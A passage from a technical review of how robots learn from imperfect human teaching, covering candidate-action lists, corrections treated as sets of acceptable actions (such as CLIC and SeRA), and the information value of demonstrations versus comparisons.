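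Lv and colleagues argue that requiring every list to contain the right action partly defeats the purpose of using lists, since teachers must then check every option carefully. Adding more actions to be safe makes a teacher less likely to omit the right one, but it also raises the ambiguity degree. In their tests where some lists omitted the right action, averaging a bounded loss over the listed actions did better than the weighting method of *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*.

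### When the student acts on what it learned

A robot's mistakes can change the situations it faces next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photo still gets the same next photo. A robot that opens the wrong drawer, for example, may reach a situation for which the training data include no list of candidate actions. If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, the robot completes a 50-step task without an error only about 36% of the time.

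Acting can also provide evidence that the lists lack. If nurses always mention drawer 2 along with drawer 3, more answers won't show which one holds the medicine, but the robot can find out by opening them. This works only if the robot can recognise the medicine and a wrong attempt is harmless. If the nurse had named two drugs to give a patient, the robot could not safely use trial and error. Trying two actions may also fail to show which is right if both seem to work but the teacher objects to one for a reason the robot cannot observe.

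These points about acting are inferences, because the proofs and experiments on partial labels described so far concern classification and other prediction tasks. Their results should carry over to a student that copies actions, as long as it stays in situations like those the teacher saw. They don't show how quickly its errors accumulate in other situations, or how well it could combine lists with the results of its own attempts.

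### When every listed action is right

Lists of the second kind need different training. Averaging over the candidates is reasonable here because all of them are right, but the student has to learn a range of actions rather than a single compromise between them. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) collected such lists for a real robot arm.

An expert first demonstrated each task. For each moment when the robot arm was about to start a new movement, the researchers rebuilt the scene as a 3D model on a web page. Remote helpers dragged a virtual arm to other positions it could reasonably move to next. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety, agreement with the instructions and consistency with the strategy used in the demonstrations. Between 51% and 98% passed, depending on the task. In the final data, each of these moments had up to ten valid actions, one performed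 by the robot and the rest only suggested.

The 47 helpers were mostly students, and 79% had no experience with robot arms. A suggestion typically took 7 to 12 seconds in the four tasks where the researchers recorded times.

The student was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through many small refinements. Different noise can produce different actions, so the policy can learn two separate options without producing an action between them. The table shows the success rate in 25 real attempts after training on the largest number of demonstrations tested for each task. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced people's suggestions with random variations on the expert's action.

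| Task | One action | Ten actions | Ten, with random variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cube in a drawer | 12% | 76% | 4% |
| Inserting a rod in a hole | 76% | 96% | 52% |
| Pouring nails from a cup | 92% | 100% | 80% |
| Sorting two cubes | 36% | 92% | 24% |
| Pressing the one unlit switch | 40% | 88% | 68% |

Averaged over all the amounts of data tested, the success rate was 39% with one action, 51% with two, 58% with five and 74% with ten. It was 43% with random variations, so the human suggestions contributed more than extra labels alone would have. With 25 attempts, the difference between 92% and 100% is two attempts, but the gains in sorting and pressing switches are much too large to be due to chance variation between attempts.

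Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. When sorting, the robot can pick up either cube first. A student trained on one action per situation often aimed somewhere between them, while one trained on ten actions learned two distinct targets. Extra actions also helped in the insertion task, which has effectively one target, because they showed more precisely where it was.

The researchers also prove that listing K independent valid actions reduces randomness in the training signal:

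variance = (variation among valid actions) / K + (variation among situations)

If both kinds of variation are 1, ten actions reduce the total from 2 to 1.1. Adding more actions can't bring it below 1, because the student still sees the same situations. The proof assumes that the suggestions vary as much as the expert's own actions would, but the check for consistency with one strategy may make them less varied.

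The lists also improved performance more than extra demonstrations that took about the same robot time. The researchers trained a second type of student to produce whole movements, starting from a set of ordinary demonstrations. Adding more expert demonstrations, which took 2.3 hours of robot time, raised its average score over the five tasks from 26% to 53%. Adding ten-action lists instead took 2.2 hours and raised the score to 73%. However, the lists took about 1.5 times as much human time to reach the same performance, so the method mainly saves robot time.

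It also depends heavily on the researchers' checks. In the drawer task, 49% of suggestions failed these checks, so nine unchecked suggestions would have included four or five bad ones on average. A student that treated all nine as valid would have learned to repeat its teachers' mistakes.

Since the robot never performs the suggested actions, the data don't include their results. A student that often chooses them can reach unfamiliar situations. To limit this risk, Song and colleagues gave each suggestion a quarter of the weight of the action the robot had performed. Where there were nine suggestions, together they still had 69% of the total weight. The researchers did not test other weightings.

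The tasks were slow tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, and each needed digital models of the objects, prepared by hand. Ten positions are also only a sample of the many acceptable ones, whereas a correction can describe a whole region of actions.

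## Turning corrections into sets of acceptable actions

When a teacher corrects a robot, there are two actions for the same situation, the robot's and the teacher's. An engineer can treat the teacher's action as an exact target, or treat the two actions as a pairwise preference, as Wang and Fitzgerald did. The engineer can also use the pair to define a region of acceptable actions, called the desired action set.

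### One correction, three readings

Suppose a robot's gripper moves across a table. Each action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 that set how fast it moves right and forward. The robot chooses (0, 0) and stays still. The best action is (0.4, 0.1), but the teacher's hand slips and she enters (0.4, 0.3).

A student that treats her action as an exact target learns to reproduce the slip. If she corrects it again in the same situation and enters (0.3, 0), a flexible network can put half its probability on each action, though neither is the best one. A simpler policy that always outputs one action would average them to (0.35, 0.15), which is closer to the best action than either. Averaging helps with random slips, but not when the two actions lead around opposite sides of a chair.

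A student that learns only the preference has to make (0.4, 0.3) more likely than (0, 0). As with DPO, it can do that while putting nearly all its probability on actions the teacher has never seen.

Under the third reading, the acceptable actions lie inside a circle around the teacher's action, with a radius of half the distance to the robot's action, or 0.25. The circle covers about 5% of the possible actions and includes the best one. If the robot had chosen (0.3, −0.4) before the second correction, the circle for that correction would have a radius of 0.2. The two circles would overlap on only 0.7% of the possible actions, still including the best one.

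Li and colleagues ran a similar test in *From Action Labels to Sets*. It had one situation, two-dimensional actions, and six or seven noisy corrections in each of ten trials. The students were energy-based models, networks that give every action a number called its energy, with lower energy meaning higher probability:

π(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC), which uses exact targets, produced separate low-energy points at individual corrections, and their pattern changed from trial to trial. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which only gives the teacher's action less energy than the robot's, assigned high probability to large areas without data. The model trained on regions consistently had its lowest energy near the best action. Shrinking the regions towards single points split its low-energy area into clusters, much as in IBC.

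### Advice as a target

Relative corrections are harder to turn into exact targets because the teacher never specifies an action. COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), an earlier family of methods, creates a target by moving the robot's action a small step in the direction the teacher indicates, then trains the robot to reproduce it.

Suppose the best speed is 0.8, the robot chooses 0, and the teacher says "faster". With a step of 0.2, the correction gives a target of 0.2, which is an improvement. After more advice, the robot chooses 0.6, but the first correction is still in its memory. Training on that correction's target of 0.2 now slows the robot down.

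D-COACH, a version for neural networks, keeps only recent corrections. This limits the harm from outdated ones but makes the student overfit to its latest movements. A later version trains a second network to predict the teacher's correction for any action. If the prediction is right, this version can replace the outdated target of 0.2 with 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

A region doesn't go out of date in this way. The region "above 0.1" is consistent with the first correction because every speed above 0.1 is closer to 0.2 than to 0. It includes both the robot's later action of 0.6 and the best speed.

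### How CLIC builds a region

The method of Li and colleagues is called CLIC, for Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections. Let a be the robot's action, b the teacher's (or a small step in the direction she gave), and |x − a| the distance between any action x and a. The simplest region is a half-space, which contains every action at least as close to b as to a:

|x − b| ≤ |x − a|

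In the gripper example, this allows 34% of all actions. CLIC narrows this set to a cone by intersecting many half-spaces. The cone starts a fraction ε of the way from a to b and has an opening angle α, so it contains the actions that lie within α/2 of the teacher's direction. The best action in the example is about 23° off the direction she gave, so a 30° cone misses it and a 100° cone includes it.

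When the teacher supplies an actual action and not just a direction, CLIC can use a ball around it:

|x − b| ≤ (1 − ε) × |b − a|

The ball is larger when the robot was further from the teacher's action. As ε approaches 1, it shrinks to the teacher's exact action.

Corrections are noisy, so CLIC gives the regions soft edges. For a ball of radius R, the degree of membership is:

m(x) = 1 / [1 + exp((|x − b| − R) / T)]

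The value is one half at the edge of the set, and the temperature T sets how quickly it falls outside. The researchers used T = 0.05 for balls. In tests with cones, a very small T made the edge too sharp for the network to learn, and a very large T barely distinguished the inside from the outside.

CLIC then draws a sample of actions from the student's policy, adds a and b, and gives each a target probability proportional to its membership times its present probability:

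target(x) = m(x) × π(x) / [sum of m(x′) × π(x′) over the sample]

The table applies this to four actions in the gripper example, with invented probabilities. For comparison, one column is based on set membership alone, without the present policy.

| Action | Membership | Present probability | Target from membership alone | CLIC's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the robot's | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
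| (0.4, 0.3), the teacher's | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| (0.4, 0.1), the best | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CLIC's target gives more weight to the best action than to the teacher's action because the student already tended to choose the best action and the teacher's correction doesn't rule it out. The same rule would have favoured a poor action inside the ball if the student had tended to choose that instead. Even so, a student trained on membership alone did much worse in the researchers' test, probably because it learned to imitate every action in the region, good or bad.

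The student's loss is the KL divergence from the target to its policy:

loss = sum of target(x) × log[target(x) / π(x)]

The loss is 1.48 in the example and falls to zero as the policy approaches the target. If the region is a single point, the target puts all its probability on the teacher's action. The loss then becomes that of IBC, which treats every other sampled action as wrong, even one almost identical to the teacher's.

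### When repeated corrections find the right action

One correction usually leaves some bad actions in its region. Li and colleagues give three conditions under which repeated corrections in the same situation would remove them all:

- The student always gives some probability to the actions that remain in every region so far.
- Whenever the student takes a bad action, there is some chance that the teacher will correct it.
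- Each correction's region contains at least one right action.

The idea is that the student eventually tries any bad action that remains, the teacher corrects it, and the new region excludes it. The proof covers tasks where the right actions form a single connected group. If there is more than one right action, the proof needs a stronger third condition, that at least one right action is in every region. Otherwise, two regions might each contain a different right action and have none in common.

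A robot that measures its position to a fraction of a millimetre will almost never be in exactly the same situation twice. CLIC therefore trains the policy on each region separately, without storing or intersecting the regions, and relies on the network to generalise to similar situations. This also lets the network keep two separate groups of actions, such as the two ways round a chair, where a strict intersection would be empty.

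### Matching the region to the feedback

The researchers tested CLIC on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T), fitting a square nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted teacher checked every second step and gave a correction if the robot's action was more than 0.2 away from the teacher's. They repeated each 160-episode run three times. The main baseline was a diffusion policy that treated corrections as exact targets.

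The table gives average success rates, calculated from the results for the four tasks. The paper reports different averages in two places, 0.93 for balls with random noise and 0.40 for the diffusion policy with the 45° error.

| Correction | CLIC with balls | CLIC with cones | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Action with random (Gaussian) noise | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
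| Action with its direction 45° off | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Direction only | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

When corrections were exact, using sets of acceptable actions offered almost no advantage. Random noise in the corrections barely affected CLIC, but the diffusion policy's score fell to 0.47 on the can task and to zero on the nut and two-arm lift tasks. It still scored 0.89 on Push-T, where actions have only two dimensions. Another diffusion method, designed for corrupted data, averaged about 0.8 with noise, but setting it up required the true actions.

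The noise was large enough to break the third condition. If the stated variance applies in every dimension, even the widest possible ball would miss the right action in about 24% of corrections. Soft edges and the large number of corrections presumably made up for this. The width of the balls is unclear because the paper lists ε = 1 for noisy corrections, which would shrink them to points. The value makes more sense if ε is the radius divided by the distance between the two actions, which would give the widest balls.

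Balls failed completely when the teacher gave only a direction. The step was 0.2, so a ball with ε = 0.5 had a radius of 0.1 and contained only actions less than 0.3 from the robot's. If the right action was 0.8 away, the ball excluded it, and the student had the same problem as with COACH. A cone extends indefinitely in the direction the teacher gave, so it can include the right action at any distance. The later COACH method averaged 0.39 with direction-only corrections.

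In the two-arm task, the teacher also corrected only one arm at a time. Learning with cone-shaped sets succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 92% for ball-shaped sets. Even the widest ball around the two arms' combined action does not contain the right action if the arm she left alone was further off than the one she corrected.

An engineer therefore has to know something about the teacher's errors before choosing a region. In the nut task, accurate corrections became less useful when the cone's angle was above 120°, because the cone then included too many bad actions. When corrections were 45° off, success fell at angles below 90°, where the cone excludes the right action. An angle of about 100° would suit both cases, but the researchers knew what kind of noise they had added and chose 30° for accurate feedback and 100° for noisy feedback. With a real person, the engineer would have to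 estimate the noise.

### Is a preference really too weak?

Even with exact corrections, PVP, the pairwise method, scored 0.44 on Push-T and zero on the other three tasks. IBC scored 0.89 on Push-T, 0.73 on the nut task, 0.69 on the can task and zero on the two-arm task. Li and colleagues conclude that preferences alone don't shape an energy-based model enough.

The same preference constrains a simpler policy much more. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around one action, making b more likely than a requires the centre of the curve to be closer to b than to a, so more than half of the probability lies in the half-space. An energy-based model can lower the energy of b slightly and leave the energies of other actions unchanged.

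CLIC has a version for Gaussian policies that trains on many such pairs, and with a 180° cone its loss reduces to an ordinary pairwise loss. Given only directions, this version succeeded 65% of the time on average, but only 6.5% on the nut task. It takes about 1 millisecond to choose an action, compared with 29 for the energy-based version, but it can represent only one way of doing a task.

### CLIC on real robots

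In the hardest real-robot comparison, an arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. CLIC succeeded from eight of ten difficult starting positions, the diffusion policy from three and IBC from one. If CLIC and the diffusion policy were equally good, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The other two methods learned from data collected while a person corrected CLIC, which could have favoured CLIC. However, CLIC did about as well when retrained from scratch on the same fixed data.

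Two other tasks tested the bell-curve version without comparing it to another method. After 74 minutes of training with directional advice, a robot always caught a ball swinging on a string within two attempts, and caught it on the first attempt 40% of the time. The movement was too fast for a person to demonstrate with the available controls. In a pouring task, the teacher took over the controls for the first 16 episodes and then switched to directional advice for fine adjustments. The success rate rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% at episode 41.

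### Keeping the regions, changing the network

CLIC no longer outperformed the diffusion policy when the student had to work from camera images. In *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods again on versions of the four simulated tasks and added a diffusion policy trained on balls to the comparison.

| Method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
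|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on balls | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Diffusion policy, exact targets | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Diffusion policy with an added pairwise loss | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| CLIC with its energy-based model | 0.77 | 0.61 |

CLIC was now worse than the ordinary diffusion policy, even with noise. The diffusion policies plan a sequence of actions at once, while CLIC chooses one at a time, so they differ in more than the type of target. The diffusion policies in the first two rows differ only in their training targets, so comparing them gives better evidence for using regions.

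A diffusion model doesn't provide the probabilities that CLIC's loss requires. The new method instead puts a ball around each of the teacher's actions in the sequence, then has the student generate its own sequence from noise. After each refinement, the method replaces any action outside its ball with the teacher's action. The student then trains on the finished sequence as if it were a demonstration. Generating these sequences took about 38% of the training time.

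The gap was also clear on a real robot. In the difficult version of the T-shaped insertion task, neither diffusion policy succeeded in any of 40 attempts after learning from demonstrations alone. After 40 more episodes of corrections, the policy trained on balls succeeded in 35 attempts and the policy trained on exact targets in 23. The method works only when the teacher takes over the controls, so it can't learn from directional advice.

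### Applying a correction to what would have happened next

All these methods learn from a correction in the situation where the teacher gave it. If she steers a car away from a barrier early, the student never encounters the more dangerous situations closer to the barrier. When the teacher intervenes, the system in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) predicts where the car would have gone if it had repeated its own action for the next few steps. It then records her action as better than the car's in each predicted situation.

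The loss has a pairwise part for the predicted situations s′ and an imitation part for the real situation s. With σ for the logistic function and τ for a scaling factor:

loss = −log σ(τ × log[π(b | s′) / π(a | s′)]) − log π(b | s)

The number of predicted steps, L, involves a compromise. If L is too small, the student learns little about the danger ahead. If it is too large, the teacher's action may no longer be suitable, since a gentle turn that would have avoided the barrier a second ago may now be too late. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a small τ, the gap between the student's performance and the teacher's is at most proportional to:

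√(training error + error in the copied preferences) + mismatch in situations

The last term measures how much the situations with preferences differ from those the student visits. Increasing L tends to reduce this difference but makes the copied preferences less accurate. In the driving simulator, success peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds.

Five students with driving licences served as teachers. After 10,000 steps, the method completed 76% of test drives and had needed 2,900 steps of human control, compared with 46% and 4,900 for PVP. PVP also succeeded 35% to 58% of the time in three tests with trained networks as teachers, so its zero scores in the CLIC experiments may partly reflect how Li and colleagues adapted it.

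The researchers then removed parts of the method, using a trained network as the teacher.

| Training signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation in real situations only | 42% |
| Teacher's action as an exact target in predicted situations | 36% |
| Preferences in predicted situations only | 4% |
| Imitation in real situations and preferences in predicted ones | 81% |

The teacher's action was often not quite right for the predicted situations, so it was a poor target for imitation there, but it was still useful in comparisons because it was better than the car's action. The 4% result supports the view that preferences alone don't narrow down the behavior enough. Preferences worked well when combined with imitation, whereas adding the pairwise loss had made the diffusion policy worse. One likely reason for the difference is that Cai and colleagues used a simpler policy that chose one action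 at a time.

The method assumes that the teacher always knows and performs the right action, and all the tests were in simulation. It doesn't require perfect predictions, though. Success fell only from 81% to 78% with a basic model of the car's motion that treated other traffic as stationary.

### Learning from what the teacher left alone

Most of a robot's experience contains no correction, but the lack of a correction is weak evidence that an action was good. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) found in *Old Experience, New Lessons* that imitating uncorrected actions usually hurt performance. On a fixed set of recordings of the nut task, it lowered the success rate from 91% to 76%.

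SeRA goes back to the old recordings and computes what later versions of the student would do in the same situations. It accepts the latest version's action if at least ten later versions are available and their actions are close together. It then draws a ball around the new action, with a radius equal to the distance between the new and old actions. For human corrections, the radius is a much smaller fraction of that distance, 0.1 in simulation.

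The table shows success rates on the fixed recordings when the researchers removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Push-T | Nut on peg | Two-arm lift | Three-piece assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| New actions as almost exact targets | 78.1% | 59.4% | 94.1% | 36.3% |
| No check for agreement | 84.5% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 9.5% |
| No new actions, human corrections only | 87.5% | 93.3% | 96.5% | 97.1% |

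The new actions added only 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points to what the student learned from human corrections. Treating them as almost exact targets made the student worse in every task, probably because its mistakes reinforced themselves, as can happen with candidate lists.

SeRA also ran on a real robot that had to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 for the version without new actions and 8 for the earlier ball-trained diffusion policy. That earlier policy also discarded any sequence that the teacher had corrected only in part. The difference between 16 and 12 could easily be due to chance.

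Versions can agree on an action and still be wrong, since they can all share the same error. The size of the ball may make this worse. If later versions choose almost the same bad action as the original, the distance between the old and new actions is close to zero, so the ball shrinks to an almost exact target around the mistake.

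## How comparisons and candidate sets measure up to demonstrations

An engineer has to decide how to divide time between collecting demonstrations, lists of candidate actions and comparisons from a teacher. A demonstration usually contains more information than a comparison if the teacher acts reliably. Comparing takes less skill than demonstrating, but the student needs two behaviours worth comparing.

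### Information in one answer

Suppose a robot has eight possible actions, all equally likely to be the only right one. An error-free demonstration identifies the right action, which gives 3 bits of information. A list of two candidates, one of them right, gives 2 bits, and a list of four gives 1 bit. A choice between two actions gives at most 1 bit.

A list of actions that are all acceptable can give the robot more information than a demonstration. If any combination of the eight actions could be acceptable, a complete list of the acceptable ones gives about 8 bits. One demonstrated action gives about 1.1 bits, because it reveals little about whether the other seven are acceptable.

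Teacher errors can make a comparison more useful than a demonstration. Ghosal and colleagues show why with a small model in which the teacher cares about exactly one of N aspects of a task. If that aspect is speed, for example, she wants the robot to be either fast or slow. Each aspect has two extreme options, such as the fastest and slowest delivery, and 2K milder ones. For the aspect she cares about, an extreme option is worth R₁ if it goes the way she wants and −R₁ if it goes the other way, and a mild option is likewise worth R₂ or −R₂. Every option for the other aspects is worth R₃, with R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0.

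In a demonstration, she chooses from all the options. In a comparison, she chooses between the two extremes of one aspect, but the student has to guess which aspect to ask about. If it guesses wrong, she answers at random. The information in a comparison is therefore:

information = [1 − H(q)] / N, where q = 1 / [1 + exp(−2βR₁)]

Here q is the chance that she picks the right extreme when the question is about the aspect she cares about, and H is the uncertainty in bits, as in the formula for information gain. The table gives results for invented values of the rewards (2, 1 and 0.5) and K (4).

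| β | One aspect: comparison / demonstration | Four aspects: comparison / demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.07 bits | 0.04 / 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.87 / 0.62 bits | 0.22 / 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 1.000 / 0.996 bits | 0.25 / 1.90 bits |

When there is only one aspect, the comparison is strictly better than the demonstration at every finite β above zero, as long as there are mild options. An unreliable demonstrator who wants the fastest delivery often picks a fairly fast one, which is weaker evidence of what she wants. The comparison leaves out the mild options, and with only one aspect there is no risk of asking about the wrong one.

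With four aspects, whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative depends on β, the teacher's reliability. A reliable teacher's demonstration is more informative because it shows both which aspect she cares about and which way she wants it to go, whereas three in four comparisons would be about an aspect she doesn't care about. If the teacher is unreliable, a comparison is still more informative, because her demonstration is often a mild option or concerns the wrong aspect.

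Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, where the reward depended on the colour of each square. They compared the most informative question of each type and gave the teacher the same β for both.

Ghosal and colleagues didn't include time or mental effort in their model, so these results compare the forms of feedback per answer. In the bottom right of the table, a demonstration provides 7.6 times as much information as a comparison. If it also takes ten times as long, the comparison provides more information per minute, at least for the first answer. The workload measurements described earlier don't settle which form is less work.

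### Misjudging the teacher

The student also needs a reasonable estimate of β to interpret the answers. If a teacher picks an option that is worth less than the best one, the probability that the student's model gives to her choice under the true reward is at most:

exp(−assumed β × shortfall)

For a shortfall of one point, this is 37% when the student assumes β = 1 and about 0.005% when it assumes β = 10. A student that overestimates β can therefore almost rule out the true reward after one mistake. Underestimating β makes the student more cautious, which did much less harm to its behaviour in the simulations.

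Some biases affect demonstrations much more than comparisons. A person who is too optimistic about how the robot will move may plan a bad demonstration, but she can still judge two deliveries that have already happened. Other biases, such as giving too little weight to later rewards, affect both.

Fitting β can partly make up for a demonstrator's systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. They measured regret on a scale where 0 matches a student that knows the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour. Regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help with an optimistic demonstrator.

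In another test of the idea, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately hard to handle. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the student could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study was small, and estimating β this way requires people to pursue a goal the engineer has given them, which may not show how reliably they pursue their own.

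### Few answers or unlimited answers

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied teachers who make no errors. Each answer from such a teacher rules out some of the possible reward functions, so the researchers compared forms of feedback by how many remain. They used a small grid with two features and drew 100 random sets of answers for each form of feedback and number of answers.

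In tests with 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations always left the fewest reward functions still possible. Comparisons left many more at first, but came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 answers. Further corrections and emergency stops, where the teacher halts the robot, soon added little.

With unlimited answers, however, Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave strictly fewer possible rewards than demonstrations, provided that the demonstrations don't already imply every ranking. A demonstration shows that the best route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, but it doesn't directly rank two poor routes. That ranking matters in another building where the best route is blocked. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations, but the experiment stopped before that happened, so the evidence for it is the proof.

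The count also favours demonstrations because a whole demonstration is one answer, even though it shows the best action at every step.

For either form, where the teaching takes place can matter more than how many answers the teacher gives. If a building's layout never makes the robot choose between two features, no feedback given there shows how to weigh them. Larian and colleagues therefore developed a method that first picks the layouts that rule out the most rewards, then the most useful answers within them. Across two kinds of task, it needed an average of about five layouts for demonstrations, seven for comparisons and nine for emergency stops. In the simpler task, the student then behaved perfectly in new layouts with every form of feedback, but it made serious mistakes when taught with the same number of randomly chosen answers. The method assumes that the teacher already knows the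 exact reward.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that people often give robots poor demonstrations because the controls are difficult, the robot has many joints or people have limited attention. But each comparison carries little information, so using both is a natural compromise. Ghosal and colleagues list Bıyık among the researchers who start with demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons.

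The cup example shows why the order can matter. Suppose the robot considers every value of w from 0 to 16 equally likely, and the teacher makes no errors. If she gives a demonstration first, her choice of route A, C or B shows that w is below 5, between 5 and 10, or above 10, respectively. The robot can then choose a comparison that halves the remaining range, leaving an average range of 2.7. If the robot starts with its best comparison instead, it tests whether w is above 8. The demonstration that follows may partly repeat the answer, and the average remaining range is 4.6.

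A demonstration is the same whenever the teacher gives it, but the robot can choose comparisons that target what it still doesn't know. The order of demonstrations and comparisons therefore matters, though less so if the robot can also influence the demonstration, for example by choosing where it starts.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that starting with demonstrations is not always best. In one of their simulations, the teacher's β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A student given these values could ask for comparisons, while one that used β = 1 for both chose worse questions and learned less.

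The objection is consistent with the cup example. If the engineer will collect both forms of feedback anyway, it makes sense to collect the demonstrations first, but if the teacher has time for only ten answers and demonstrates badly, it may be better to skip demonstrations.

### Drift and copied mistakes

A student can also copy demonstrations without inferring a reward, which is called behaviour cloning. As with candidate lists, one mistake can put the student in a situation the teacher never showed, where it is more likely to make another. The information counts do not account for this problem.

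Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one. On average, it spends about 37 steps of a 100-step task off course, and about 114 steps of a 200-step task. If it could recover from each mistake within one step, the averages would be 1 and 2. When mistakes are rare and the robot can't recover, the number of steps it spends off course grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

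One remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the student acts and the teacher names the action she would have taken in each situation the student reaches. The training data then include the student's own mistakes and how to correct them. But the teacher has to give exact actions for situations she didn't create. A student that infers a reward from demonstrations can instead practise recovering by trial and error, if it has somewhere safe to do so.

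Neither behaviour cloning nor DAgger corrects the teacher's consistent mistakes. If she always goes through doorways too fast, the student learns to do the same.

### How a student can surpass its teacher

A teacher may recognise a better action even if she wouldn't have chosen it herself. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, use this to train a student that can do better than its teacher. At any step, the student can show her two actions and ask which is better. She compares them by how well things would go if she took over afterwards:

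score of action a = Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the teacher's usual policy. For comparing actions, Zhan and colleagues instead assume perfect behaviour afterwards, which is harder to imagine.

Suppose the teacher usually takes a doorway at full speed and scores 6 on average because of spills. She can see that slowing down there and then carrying on as usual would score 8. A student that copies her scores 6, while one that follows her preferences scores 8. If V(s) is her average total reward from situation s, the student's advantage over her is:

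student's total − teacher's total = average sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) along the student's path

If the student always takes the action the teacher scores highest, no term is negative. The student does strictly better than the teacher whenever it reaches a situation where her usual action isn't the best one. If the teacher already acts perfectly, the student can only match her.

The student may still miss the best policy. Suppose there is also a side corridor where a skilled driver would score 10, but the teacher would hit the wall and score 5. She advises against entering it because she imagines herself driving, so the student never learns how good it is. Her preferences help the student improve one decision at a time, but not find a plan that requires several decisions she would get wrong.

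Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far and lists the actions that at least one of them ranks best. If only one action remains, the student takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks about two actions from the list. For the simpler problem of one decision per round, the guarantees after T rounds are, leaving out constants and slowly growing terms:

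total regret ≤ min(√T, d/Δ)

number of questions ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²)

Δ is the smallest margin by which the teacher prefers the best action to any other, and d measures how complicated her preferences could be. If Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the d²/Δ² limit on questions becomes 100 times larger, so near-ties can leave the student asking a question in every round. Even then, the guaranteed average regret per round falls to a tenth if the number of rounds grows 100 times larger. Sekhari and colleagues give similar guarantees for tasks with many steps by running a separate copy of the algorithm for each step.

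The guarantees assume that one of the functions the student considers correctly describes the teacher's preferences. The teacher also has to foresee the consequences of a single action, which may be hard when the effects appear much later.

### Where comparisons fall short

A comparison can't identify a good action that the student never produces. Suppose an untrained robot opens a drawer in one of every 1,000 attempts. If the teacher compares random pairs of attempts, about 99.8% of the pairs contain two failures. Her answers can still help if one failure comes closer to success than the other, but that is often hard to judge, as it was in Yu's experiment with crashing landers. A demonstration avoids the problem by showing the robot a success, and so does a candidate set if the teacher thinks of the actions herself.

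Rare dangers are also hard to learn about from random pairs. In one of Larian and colleagues' tasks, the reward gave touching lava a weight of −8 and being next to it a weight of −2. When questions were chosen at random, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. Teachers tended to stop the robot just before it touched the lava, while most of the random pairs didn't differ in whether the robot touched it.

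If 2% of trajectories touch lava, for example, only about 4% of random pairs contain one trajectory that touches it and one that doesn't, and there is a 45% chance that 20 random comparisons include no such pair. An engineer can choose pairs that include the danger, but only if she already knows what it is. Demonstrations have a similar gap. A careful teacher never touches the lava, so her demonstrations show that she avoids it, but not whether she would cross it to save an hour.

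Comparisons also become less useful as tasks get longer. In a 1,000-step task, a demonstration gives the student an action for every step, while a comparison of two attempts gives it at most one bit about all 2,000 steps.

Clearer questions don't remove these limits, as CLARIFY's results on the hardest tasks showed.

### Six forms of feedback on the same tasks

Metz and colleagues tested six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments: six walking or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. The forms were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions. Scripts generated 10,000 examples of each form, mostly about segments of up to 50 steps. The researchers fitted a reward model to each form, used it to train agents and repeated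 this with five datasets.

Other forms of feedback matched or outperformed comparisons in every environment. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best students, though demonstrations were best for Swimmer. With fewer examples, performance dropped relatively little for comparisons and more for ratings and descriptions.

As noise in the feedback increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons matched the true reward much less closely. Models trained on descriptions declined less. Those trained on demonstrations matched it less well to begin with, but noise affected them less.

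A reward model that closely matched the true reward didn't always produce a good student, however. In the Ant environment the match was close, but the student fell short of the expert. Some students in Humanoid came close to the expert even though the match was worse. A reward model can evidently be inaccurate about much of the student's behaviour and still lead it towards good actions.

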